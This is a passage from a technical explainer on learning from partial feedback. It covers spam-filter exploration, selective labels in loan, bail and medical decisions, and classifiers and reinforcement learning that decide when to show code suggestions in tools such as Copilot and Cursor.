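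The other approach uses a margin-based learner with no deliberate exploration. Unlike the perceptron, such a learner also changes its weights when it is right by only a narrow margin. Good mail that just reaches the inbox can therefore move the boundary back towards accepting, which probably explains much of the advantage. This approach gives no guarantee for a kind of mail that the filter already rejects confidently, as it would the invoices after a long run of fakes.

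Bayesian methods explore less as the filter gathers evidence. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, studied Thompson sampling for a logistic regression classifier. The classifier keeps a probability distribution over its possible weights. For each item, it draws one set of weights and acts as if they were correct. The same idea can be applied to the filter that counts invoices. If all spam rates were equally likely at the start, then after two fakes there is a 0.7³ = 34% chance that the true rate is below 0.7, so the filter delivers the next invoice with a probability of 34%. After 20 fakes and no genuine invoices, the probability is 0.7²¹, or about 0.06%.

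Grant and Leslie proved that the regret of Thompson sampling with d features is at most of order √(dT log T). An earlier method had a bound of order d² log(T) √T, which is over 1,000 times as large with 100 features, ignoring constants. This comparison somewhat favors Thompson sampling, because its bound is an average over the weights considered plausible at the start, while the earlier bound holds for any weights. In simulations, though, a practical approximation of Thompson sampling also beat existing methods. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* has since added two methods, one of which can build on any suitable online regression algorithm. Its experiments involved choosing between language models to balance cost against accuracy, so they provide little evidence about email.

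A filter can also test a blocked sender with a run of emails. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) analyses a simpler problem with no features, in which every change of action also adds to the learner's loss. Applied to a single sender, its method would start delivering emails and continue for as long as delivery had done better than blocking since the test began. The test would end after the first spam from a bad sender but could continue indefinitely for a good one, so the filter wouldn't have to keep rediscovering the same false alarm.

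### What email services do

All these methods assume that delivering an email reveals whether it was spam, but users don't report all the spam they see. Suppose that 99% of the mail a filter rejects is spam and that users report one in five of the spam emails they receive. If the filter delivers a rejected email and no user reports it, the email is still 98.8% likely to be spam. The filter would have to deliver dozens of emails of the same kind and compare report rates to estimate how many are spam. Users would report about ten of 50 delivered invoices if all were fake, and about two if only a fifth were.

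Asking people directly avoids this problem. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) describes how Microsoft's Hotmail polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day. Hotmail picked incoming messages at random, regardless of whether the filter was about to deliver, junk or delete them, and sent the volunteer a special copy asking whether the message was good or spam. Each volunteer got at most one request a day. A patent, *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, describes a similar system that exempts messages chosen for polling from the filter's usual treatment so that the user can vote on them.

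Chang and colleagues had about 2.67 million labelled messages from April and May 2007, or 44,000 a day, of which some 18,000 were good. If the filter wrongly rejected one good email in 1,000, the poll would include about 18 examples a day. That is enough to measure the overall false-alarm rate and correct mistakes that affect many users, but not to find a problem with one person's mail. The poll also excluded messages that Hotmail deleted immediately, such as those from known spammers, so a sender blocked by mistake could go unnoticed.

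For users outside the poll, the researchers estimated how much of each person's mail was spam and made the filter stricter for those who got more. They couldn't count the spam in the junk folder, so they used the filter's overall precision, the share of rejected mail that really is spam:

$$\text{spam share} \approx \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{emails filtered} + \text{emails reported}}{\text{all emails received}}$$

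If a user gets 1,000 emails, the filter rejects 400 at 90% precision and the user reports 50, the estimated share of spam is 41%. The researchers tested this adjustment on mail from senders with a mixed record, using volunteers' labels to simulate the reports. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the filter caught 37% of the spam without the adjustment and 43% with it when users reported a fifth of the spam that reached them. A second formula that added a guess at the unreported spam did better when reports were rare and worse when they were common. In a separate test where the filter had labels for all the mail in each user's sample, including mail it would have rejected, personalisation raised the share of spam caught from 38.2% to 60.8%.

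The formula applies the same precision to everyone, so the original problem remains for individual users. If only half of the 400 rejected emails in the example were really spam, the true share of spam would be 25%, assuming the user reported every spam email that got through. The filter would still use its estimate of 41%, and so become stricter with a user whose good mail it was already hiding.

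## Loan and bail decisions as training data

A bank's loan files show which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Courts have the same gap, because they find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A spam filter can deliver some of the mail it would normally reject and learn from the result, but a bank working from old files can't go back and lend to the people it turned down.

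The decision-makers also knew things that aren't in the files. A loan officer may have spoken to the applicant's employer, and a judge sees who has come to court to support the defendant. Their decisions are worth learning from because they draw on this information, but it also makes the recorded outcomes misleading.

### The decision, the recorded outcome and the truth

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe the problem with four variables. For a loan, X is the applicant's record, U is everything relevant that the record omits, D is 1 if the officer accepts and 0 if not, and Y* is 1 if the applicant would repay. The data contain X, D and the recorded outcome Y:

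$$Y = \begin{cases} Y^* & \text{if } D = 1 \\ \text{missing} & \text{if } D = 0 \end{cases}$$

A bank wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with a given record would repay. A classifier trained on past decisions estimates P(D = 1 | X), the chance that an officer would accept an applicant with that record. A classifier trained on recorded outcomes estimates P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of repayment among accepted applicants with that record.

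Suppose 200 applicants have identical records, but half of them show a good sign that the file omits. Officers accept these 100, and 90 of them repay. If the bank had lent to the other 100, 40 would have repaid. The true repayment rate for this record is

$$P(Y^*{=}1 \mid X) = \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{accepted}} \times 0.9 + \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{rejected}} \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

The data supply every number here except the 0.4. What a classifier learns about this record depends on its training labels:

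| Training labels | Score for this record |
|---|---|
| Officers' decisions | 50% |
| Outcomes of accepted applicants | 90% |
| The same, with rejected applicants counted as defaults | 45% |
| Everyone's true outcome | 65% |

The error can be expensive. Suppose the bank gains 0.2 units on a loan that is repaid and loses 0.8 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. The officers made 10 units on their 100 loans. A classifier that scores this record at 90% would accept all 200 applicants and predict a profit of 20. In fact 70 of them would default, and the bank would lose 30. A test on held-out loans wouldn't reveal the problem, because the officers picked those borrowers too, and the score of 90% would look perfectly calibrated.

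### Copying a bias

Training on the officers' decisions avoids the problem of missing outcomes, since every file contains a decision. But the classifier then learns whatever the officers did, including their prejudices. Suppose 80% of applicants from each of two districts would repay, and officers accept 80% of those from the north and 40% of those from the south. The classifier scores northerners at 0.8 and southerners at 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects every southerner, so it treats them worse than the officers did. Individual officers' random errors would partly average out over many files, but a shared bias would not.

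Training on outcomes would score both districts at 80% if the officers' choices within each district were unrelated to repayment. However, prejudiced officers may also demand stronger evidence from southerners. The few southerners they approve would then repay more often than the average southern applicant, and the classifier would overrate the south.

A model of the decisions is still useful for studying the people who made them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained one on judges' bail decisions and concluded that judges treat noise as signal.

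Counting rejected cases as bad outcomes confuses the decision with the outcome. Medical researchers often do the same when they record untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) points out that doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a classifier trained on such records may also recommend fewer tests for women.

### Why reweighting the accepted cases fails

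The standard correction for an unrepresentative sample is importance weighting, which the Banditron also uses. Each accepted case is weighted by the inverse of its probability of acceptance, 1/P(D = 1 | X). If officers accept 80% of employees and 20% of freelancers, weights of 1.25 and 5 restore the original mix of applicants. A bank has to estimate these probabilities from its files, whereas the Banditron sets its own.

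In the example of the 200 applicants, everyone has the same record and the same 50% chance of acceptance, so each accepted applicant gets a weight of 2. The weighted repayment rate is (2 × 90)/(2 × 100), which is still 90%. Weighting can correct the mix of records, but not a difference between accepted and rejected people with the same record. It requires the decision to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record.

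Reweighting also requires that officers accept at least some applicants with every kind of record. If the bank recorded the good sign in its files, the decision would no longer depend on anything hidden, but reweighting would still fail because officers accepted nobody without the sign, so there would be no loans to those applicants to give more weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such gaps are typical of expert decisions, because experts reject clear cases every time. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the data may contain no outcomes for them.

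### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Other judges' cases can supply some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, and a lenient judge releases some whom a strict judge would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this difference in a method called contraction, which tests whether a classifier would choose better than the judges.

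Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss their court date. We know from the files what all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants did, so we can let the classifier jail the 20 it scores as riskiest and count how many of the other 70 missed court. If eight did, the classifier chose better than the strict judge, who released the same number. This tests a combined policy in which the lenient judge jails ten people and the classifier jails another 20.

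Contraction tests an already trained classifier. It depends on random assignment of cases to judges, and it can't evaluate the classifier at release rates above that of the most lenient judge. It also doesn't supply training labels for the people whom every judge would jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. In their simulations, based on real cases, releasing defendants by predicted risk could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without increasing crime. They found similar results in a national dataset. No court had tried the policy, however, and the 42% depends on estimates of how defendants whom the judges had jailed would have behaved if released.

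### Assignment as a natural experiment

Chen and colleagues use the same differences to train a classifier. They treat the assignment of officers as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This requires that officers differ in how they decide and that, among applicants with the same record, assignment is unrelated to the hidden information and to repayment. A bank that sends its hardest cases to senior officers would break the second condition unless the record showed what made those cases hard. An officer who teaches borrowers to manage their money would also break it.

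Even then, the data usually give only a range for the true repayment rate. The lowest possible rate assumes that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, and the highest assumes that all of them would have repaid. Because each officer z sees a similar mix of applicants, the truth has to lie within every officer's range:

$$\max_z P(D{=}1, Y{=}1 \mid X, z) \;\le\; P(Y^*{=}1 \mid X) \;\le\; \min_z \big[P(D{=}1, Y{=}1 \mid X, z) + P(D{=}0 \mid X, z)\big]$$

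Suppose the officers in the example were strict, and a lenient officer gets another 200 applicants of the same kind. This officer accepts the 100 with the good sign and 60 of the others, of whom 24 repay:

| Officer | Accepted | Repaid | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 of 200 | 90 | 45% | 95% |
| Lenient | 160 of 200 | 114 | 57% | 77% |

A bank that breaks even at an 80% repayment rate can't tell from the strict officers' files alone whether it should lend to everyone with this record. Adding the lenient officer's files shows that the true rate is somewhere between 57% and 77%, so the bank would lose money even at the top of that range.

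To train a classifier on such ranges, Chen and colleagues label each record with the prediction that could increase the error rate least in the worst case, compared with the best prediction. They count every wrong prediction equally, so the best prediction is "will repay" whenever the true repayment rate is above 50%. If the range is 45% to 95%, predicting "will repay" adds at most 10 percentage points of error, which happens if the true rate is 45%. Predicting "will default" adds up to 90 points, which happens if the true rate is 95%. The record gets the label "will repay" with a weight of 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Any classifier that accepts weighted examples can then learn from these labels.

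There is an exact answer under the stronger assumption that the extra people whom the lenient officer accepted are typical of everyone with the record. The answer is then the repayment rate of those extra people, which is the difference between the two officers in repaid loans divided by the difference in accepted applicants. In the example, this gives (114 − 90)/(160 − 100), or 40%, while the true rate is 65%. The estimate is wrong because all of the extra people lacked the good sign, so they were not typical.

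Suppose instead that the strict officer accepts 60 of the 100 applicants with the sign and 20 of the 100 without it, while the lenient officer accepts 90 and 50. The lenient officer now accepts 30 more people from each group. The strict officer's borrowers repay 62 loans and the lenient officer's repay 101, so the formula gives (101 − 62)/(140 − 80), which is 65%. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings because it limits how the hidden information can affect the decision or the outcome.

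The researchers tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten officers, assigned them to applicants at random and hid the outcomes of the applicants these officers rejected. To represent information missing from the records, they used the part of repayment that a model couldn't predict from those records. Reweighting did about as well as no correction. The new methods' advantage over training on accepted cases grew as the unrecorded information had more influence on the decisions. The method based on ranges did better than the exact formula, even in simulations designed to satisfy the formula's assumption. The researchers suggest that the formula is unstable because it divides one estimate by another. Real officers had approved all 10,459 loans, so the data include no applicants whom a bank had turned down.

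### Improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

A bank or regulator may only need to know whether a different rule would be better than the one in use, not the true repayment rate. Under US employment law, for example, it matters whether a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's legitimate interests. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows how to answer such questions without assuming anything about how officers chose whom to accept.

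They compare rules by their error rates for two groups of people and by how far apart the groups' acceptance rates are. They fill in each missing outcome with the existing rule's own decision, because that rule is hardest to beat if it would have been right about every missing case. If another rule makes fewer errors even then, it makes fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes really are.

Suppose an existing rule rejects everyone in one group, the people with the record in the example, and an alternative accepts them all. In the strict officers' files, the existing rule is wrong about the 90 people who repaid. The alternative is wrong about the 10 who defaulted and, in the worst case, all 100 whose outcomes are missing. It could therefore make 110 errors against the existing rule's 90, so it isn't guaranteed to be an improvement. In the lenient officer's files, the existing rule is wrong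 about the 114 people who repaid. The alternative is wrong about at most 86 people, the 46 who defaulted and the 40 whose outcomes are missing, so it makes at least 28 fewer errors.

Liu and colleagues prove that if some rule could improve on the existing one in this least favourable case, a single rule reduces the error rate for both groups without widening the gap in acceptance rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to find the rule with the largest guaranteed reduction. The method needs some known good outcomes and some known bad ones for every kind of record, so it does not cover defendants whom no judge ever releases. It also counts a wrongly rejected applicant and a default as equally bad, unlike the bank in the example. The work is theoretical so far, and the researchers are still developing software and applications.

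### Learning from decisions when experts agree

Even lenient judges provide no outcome data on cases that everyone rejects. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed using the decision itself as the label for these cases. They train a classifier to predict the experts' decisions. If the predicted chance of acceptance is below 5%, they add the case to the training data as a negative example. They use the recorded outcome for accepted cases and leave out the remaining rejections. This assumes that experts are right when they agree, which is plausible if they agree because of knowledge and not habit or prejudice.

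The method has no effect on the 200 loan applicants. Their chance of acceptance is 50%, so none of them counts as a case of agreement. When hidden information leads experts to decide differently on the same record, the method neither solves nor worsens the problem.

The researchers tested the method on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the recorded outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, adding the workers' confident rejections did not change overall performance, probably because there were few of them. The method helped only after the researchers replaced the decisions and outcomes with partly invented ones that contained many confident and correct rejections.

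A confident prediction may also reflect one person's habits. If one worker takes all the calls on Sunday nights and rejects every report of a certain kind, the classifier will predict rejection with near certainty, although other workers might have decided differently. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's cases counted slightly more. It treats a confident prediction as agreement among workers only if the prediction doesn't depend heavily on one or a few of them.

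The researchers also used the decisions because the recorded outcome can be too narrow. Many children at risk need help but not removal from their homes, and call workers take this into account. To test whether decisions could fill this gap, the researchers used real emergency-room measurements and simulated 20 experts who chose which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospitalisation, but older patients and those in severe pain also needed priority.

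A classifier trained on hospitalisation alone ranked a random patient who needed priority above one who didn't 79.6% of the time. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised this to about 86%, even in simulations where a classifier trained only on their decisions did worse than chance. The test was favourable because the simulated experts were very accurate about the patients whom the hospitalisation records missed. Every patient's outcome was known in these simulations, so the gain came from a better training target and not from filling in missing outcomes.

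The researchers then gave the experts a bias against women:

| Simulated bias | Hospitalisation only | With expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts reject all women | 79.5% | 81.6% |
| All experts reject 80% of the women who need priority | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| All experts reject all women | 79.5% | 60.2% |

The method is robust to a bias that some experts don't share or that affects only some of their decisions. When every expert rejects every woman, the classifier learns the bias as if it were expertise, because both appear in the data as agreement. The researchers suggest treating a large change in the gap between groups' selection rates as a warning sign. The method changed the gap between women and men by 59 percentage points in the worst case and by 10 to 21 points in the milder ones. A large change doesn't prove bias, though, because correcting an unfair outcome measure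 would also change the gap.

On 46,544 real hotline calls, a classifier trained on the combined labels was better than one trained on placement records alone at identifying cases where the investigator confirmed the report or the family was offered services. The two predicted placement about equally well. Among the quarter of calls that the combined classifier scored highest, 50.0% involved a Black child, compared with 48.8% for the classifier trained on placement and 51.9% for the one trained on decisions. The researchers could measure accuracy only on investigated calls, because only those have outcomes, so the test doesn't show whether the method was right about the calls that workers turned away.

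### Estimating the missing outcomes

Another approach is to let the classifier fill in the missing labels itself. Chang and Wiens first train a classifier on patients who had a test. They use its predictions as provisional labels for untested patients, retrain on everyone, and repeat until the predictions stop changing. For each patient, they minimise

$$\ell(q, \hat{y}) + q\,\ell(\tilde{y},\ \hat{y}\,\hat{t}\,)$$

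where ℓ is the cross-entropy and ŷ is the predicted chance of illness. The label q is the test result if there is one and the previous prediction if not. The recorded label ỹ counts untested patients as healthy, and t̂ is the estimated chance that a patient like this gets a test. For an untested patient, the second term lowers the predicted chance of illness, and lowers it more if a test was likely. The aim is to offset the tendency of a classifier trained on the records to rate often-tested groups as more ill than rarely tested ones.

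This method assumes that the record contains everything needed to predict the outcome. It fails in the loan example because the record is incomplete. The first classifier scores the record at 90%, so the rejected applicants get labels of 0.9, and the repeated training ends at about 91%.

When the assumption holds, the method's main benefit is reliability. On simulated data in which a quarter of patients were tested, it typically ranked a random ill patient above a random healthy one 78.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for training on tested patients alone and 65.7% for counting untested patients as healthy. But across versions of the simulation, the method never fell below 76.8%, while training on tested patients alone fell as low as 62.3%. The method's accuracy also differed less between the two groups of patients.

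Chang and Wiens also used the records of 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of the patients had received the relevant blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and simulated doctors who tested fewer people. Their method scored 62.0%, compared with 59.3% for the next best method and 63.3% for a classifier trained on every patient's diagnosis. Chance is 50%, so even the classifier with all the labels was not much better than guessing.

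### Real decisions and simulated ones

Researchers testing any of these remedies have to choose between real decisions and complete outcomes. With real decisions, nobody knows the outcomes of the rejected cases. To have every outcome, researchers must start with cases whose outcomes are all on record, then simulate the decisions and hide some of the labels.

| Remedy | Decisions in the tests | Outcomes of rejected cases |
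|---|---|---|
| Comparing lenient and strict judges | Real | Known only for people another judge would have released |
| Expert agreement | Real for the hotline, simulated for the emergency room | Unknown for the hotline, known for the emergency room |
| Assignment as a natural experiment | Simulated | Known, then hidden |
| Estimating missing outcomes | Simulated | Known, then hidden |
| Guaranteed improvements (2026) | No test yet | No test yet |

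The simulations also tend to satisfy the assumptions of the method they are testing. Chen and colleagues assigned their simulated officers at random, as their method requires. The simulated doctors in the sepsis test based their decisions on recorded information, as Chang and Wiens assume. Real decisions may meet neither condition, so these results show how well each method works when its assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

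A bank could get better evidence by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, much as a spam filter delivers some suspicious mail. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, notes earlier work showing that a fixed acceptance rule without such exploration can prevent later rules from ever becoming as good as possible. The bank would lose money when these borrowers default, but a small sample might be enough to measure the missing 40%. Courts would find it harder to justify releasing defendants at random, so differences between judges may remain the best evidence for bail decisions.

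## Predicting which code suggestions programmers accept

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with millions of users, shows a code suggestion in grey text when the programmer pauses. The programmer accepts it by pressing Tab or rejects it by typing something else, usually within seconds. Programmers therefore label large numbers of suggestions as they work.

Programmers reject most code suggestions, and looking at each one takes time. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on programmers' accept and reject decisions to hide suggestions they are unlikely to accept. The data came from two weeks of work in 2022 by 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions and they accepted 33,523, or 19.9% (the paper gives 21.4%).

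This classifier is meant to predict whether a programmer will accept or reject a suggestion, so every logged decision is a correct label. It is harder to determine how likely acceptance must be to justify interrupting the programmer, and whether a rejection means the code was bad.

### When a suggestion saves time

Mozannar and colleagues compare the time a piece of code takes with and without the suggestion. Let V be the time to read and check the suggestion, L any time spent waiting for it, E the time to edit it after accepting it, and W the time to write the code by hand. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected time with the suggestion is

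$$V + L + pE + (1-p)W$$

Without the suggestion it is W. Showing the suggestion saves time if the first amount is smaller, which means that V + L must be less than p(W − E). The suggestion is therefore worth showing only if

$$p > P^{*} = \frac{V + L}{W - E}$$

Suppose that reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 25, and editing an accepted suggestion takes 5. With no wait, the threshold is 3/(25 − 5), or 15%. If the programmer also has to wait a second for the suggestion to appear, the threshold rises to 20%.

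The formula assumes that editing an accepted suggestion is quicker than writing the code, and that a rejected suggestion is no help. But a programmer may reject a suggestion and still get an idea from it. If that cuts the writing time from 25 seconds to 23, a rejected suggestion adds only 1 second overall, and the threshold falls to 1/(23 − 5), or about 6%.

The researchers couldn't calculate the threshold for each suggestion because the times were too hard to predict. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation and was hardly better than always guessing the median. They instead used a simpler condition, requiring that a chosen share of the hidden suggestions, such as 95%, be ones the programmer would have rejected.

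### Deciding before the suggestion exists

Generating a suggestion that nobody will see wastes computing time, so the classifier has two stages. The first stage uses only information available before Copilot generates the new suggestion, such as the code so far, the programmer's last five actions and the features of the last five suggestions. The second stage also uses the new suggestion, including its length, its Python keywords and the confidence score from Copilot's own model. Both stages use XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

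The first stage makes the decision alone only if it is nearly certain. The measure of certainty is the entropy H(p), the same formula that gave the information in a yes-or-no answer about an image. With p₁ and p₂ as the two stages' estimates of the chance of acceptance, the rule is

$$\text{show the suggestion if}\quad \begin{cases} p_1 \ge t_1, & \text{when } H(p_1) \le t_r \\ p_2 \ge t_2, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

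Suppose t_r is 0.3 and t₁ is 0.5. If the first stage estimates a 5% chance of acceptance, the entropy is 0.29, so the system never generates the suggestion. If the estimate is 20%, the entropy is 0.72, so Copilot generates the suggestion and the second stage decides whether to show it.

For programmers not in its training data, the second stage had an AUC of 0.780, meaning that it ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 78.0% of the time. The first stage had an AUC of only 0.631, so much of the useful information is in the suggestion itself. Copilot's confidence score and the suggestion's length alone gave an AUC of 0.71.

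The second stage was 81.1% accurate, only slightly better than the 78.9% it would have achieved by always predicting a rejection. The suggestions it scored as most likely to be rejected included single brackets and the endings of half-typed words, such as "agonal()" when a programmer was in the middle of typing "diagonal()".

The second stage's probabilities were off by an average of 10 percentage points, although Mozannar and colleagues describe it as well calibrated. An error of that size matters when the threshold is around 15%. They chose the three thresholds on a separate part of the logs to avoid relying on the raw probabilities. On the test data, the share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected was within 0.3 percentage points of the target.

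### Hiding half the suggestions

If computing time doesn't matter, the system can generate every suggestion and leave the decision to the second stage. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test data, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. For every 1,000 suggestions, 225 of which programmers accepted, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
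| Hidden by the filter | 46 | 483 | 529 |
| Still shown | 179 | 292 | 471 |
| All suggestions | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 179/471, or 38%. The paper projects 45.6% because it multiplies the 225 acceptances by 1 − 0.046, which removes only about 10, instead of subtracting 46. The researchers say they expect their figure to be an overestimate, but they don't mention this reason. A more cautious setting hides 25.3% of suggestions, of which 94.7% were rejected, and avoids generating 12.9%. Because of the same mistake, the paper's summary reports that the acceptance rate rises by 7.2 points for this setting instead of 5.8.

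The filter's false-alarm rate is 46/225, so programmers would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. Whether the filter saves time overall depends on how long programmers spend reading suggestions. With the times in the earlier example, hiding 529 suggestions saves 1,587 seconds of reading and loses 46 × 20 = 920 seconds of help, a net gain of about 11 minutes. If programmers would have spent only one second on each hidden suggestion, because they type straight past most of them, the result is a net loss of about 6.5 minutes.

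The researchers could do this calculation because Copilot had shown every suggestion in the logs. Once a filter is in use, programmers can't accept or reject the suggestions it hides, so its later training data lack those decisions, just as a bank's loan files don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets the programmer see a hidden suggestion, which would recover some of the missing decisions. GitHub has since built a minimal version of their method into Copilot.

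### What a rejection leaves out

A rejection in the logs may mean that the code was wrong, or that the programmer was busy and never read it. To find out what programmers were doing, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2024) recorded 21 people as they worked on short tasks with Copilot. Each participant then watched the recording and labelled every moment with one of 12 activities.

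| Activity | Accepted, if this was the activity while the suggestion was on screen | Accepted, if this was the activity just before |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a suggestion | 80% | 56% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 10% | 58% |
| Writing new code | 7% | 31% |
| Writing a prompt | 11% | 22% |

A classifier correctly predicted 61.9% of these participants' verdicts without knowing the activity, and 83.6% when it was given the activity. The first figure is lower than the accuracy of always predicting a rejection, which would have been right about 66% of the time because the participants accepted only about a third of suggestions.

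The second figure is probably too high, because some of the activity labels reveal whether the suggestion was accepted. "Deferring thought for later" means accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, and 98% of suggestions with that label were accepted. Participants who read a suggestion and then typed something else were told to label the whole moment as typing, which is also how people reject suggestions. The last column of the table better reflects what an editor could know in advance. The differences there are smaller, but people were still more than twice as likely to accept a suggestion they had been waiting for as one that came while they were writing a prompt.

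Any classifier trained on logs is limited by missing information about what the programmer is doing. Suppose a programmer accepts one kind of suggestion 80% of the time when reading suggestions and 7% when writing, and spends equal time on each. If the logs don't distinguish the two activities, a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every such suggestion a score of 43.5%. With a threshold of 15%, it shows all of them, including the half that interrupt the programmer's writing and are usually rejected.

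In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) built a filter that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. It uses typing speed, pauses, undo commands and similar signals, without looking at the code, and requests a suggestion only if the predicted chance of acceptance is at least 10%. After they installed it at their research centre, requests fell by about 35% and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

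The filter can't account for all of that increase. Even if programmers would have rejected every suggestion it prevented, the acceptance rate would have risen only to 28% (18.4/0.65). The rest may have come from people getting used to the tool or doing different work. Only nine developers used it regularly, and the researchers compared two periods instead of running a randomised test. They also counted 30 seconds of inactivity as a rejection, so a developer who answered the phone would have been recorded as rejecting the code.

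Some classifiers perform well by learning who accepts suggestions, without looking at the suggestions. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 66,000 verdicts by 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the verdicts and tested it on the rest. The network was right 97.3% of the time, compared with about 90% for always predicting a rejection and 57.4% for the company's existing filter. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the network was right 92.2% of the time.

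The network's 12 inputs describe the developer's past week, the project's past week and the version of the editor, but not the suggestion being judged. Jiang and colleagues had tried features such as the suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code, but these differed too little between accepted and rejected suggestions. The editor version mattered most, followed by the share of suggestions the developer had recently accepted. The editor version stood in for the version of the underlying model, which the company kept confidential.

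The network could only predict this well from such inputs if acceptances were heavily concentrated among certain developers, projects and versions. The company can use it to identify who finds the tool useful, but it is a poor way to choose between two suggestions for the same person, since both get nearly the same score. It could also get stuck like the spam filter that blocked all invoices, because a developer who rejects many suggestions one week would be shown few the next week. Jiang and colleagues note that the most important factor, whether the code matches what the developer intends to write, can't be observed when the model generates the code.

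### When acceptance becomes the goal

A classifier that predicts acceptance can also select the highest-scoring of several suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour short fragments, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion. If each line of a seven-line function has an independent 90% chance of being right, a programmer who accepts only correct code will accept the first line 90% of the time and the whole function 48% of the time. Yet suggesting the whole function yields an average of 3.3 accepted lines, compared with 0.9 for the first line alone.

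They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with known solutions. For each problem, they cut the correct solution off after each token (a word or part of a word) and had a classifier score all the resulting pieces. Every piece was a correct beginning, so the best choice was the complete solution. When they gave the classifier only the problem description, the highest-scoring piece could be almost any length. When they also gave it the first one, two or three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring piece was at most a fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the 164 problems, and a single token for at least 40.

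Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, in which case the classifier partly learned what was common in its training data. This version of the classifier also had no information about the programmer's session. But GitHub found a similar problem in its product. *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings face the same general problem.

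GitHub now also measures how many characters programmers accept and keep. A newer model increased this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments, the opposite of the fault Mozannar and colleagues found. To correct this, GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

### Training the model to stay silent

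A separate filter leaves the suggestions unchanged. Cursor, which makes a code editor, instead trains its suggestion model directly on programmers' accept and reject decisions. In a September 2025 company post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe using reinforcement learning to teach the model both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing.

In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

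$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows a suggestion only above that threshold. Rewards of 1 − t and −t produce a threshold of t. The rule based on time saved and wasted has the same form. With the earlier times, an accepted suggestion saves 25 − 5 − 3 = 17 seconds and a rejected one wastes 3. Dividing both by 20 gives rewards of 0.85 and −0.15, so the threshold is again 15%. According to Jackson and colleagues, an outside programmer found in 2022 that Copilot had a filter that used logistic regression with 11 features and a 15% cut-off. They could only guess that it was predicting acceptance.

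The training method is called policy gradient. It changes the model's weights θ in the direction that increases the average reward J:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's output, π is the probability of that output, and R is the reward. An acceptance makes the output more likely in similar situations, and a rejection makes it less likely. Like the Banditron, the model chooses its outputs partly at random, so it sometimes makes a suggestion where it would usually make none.

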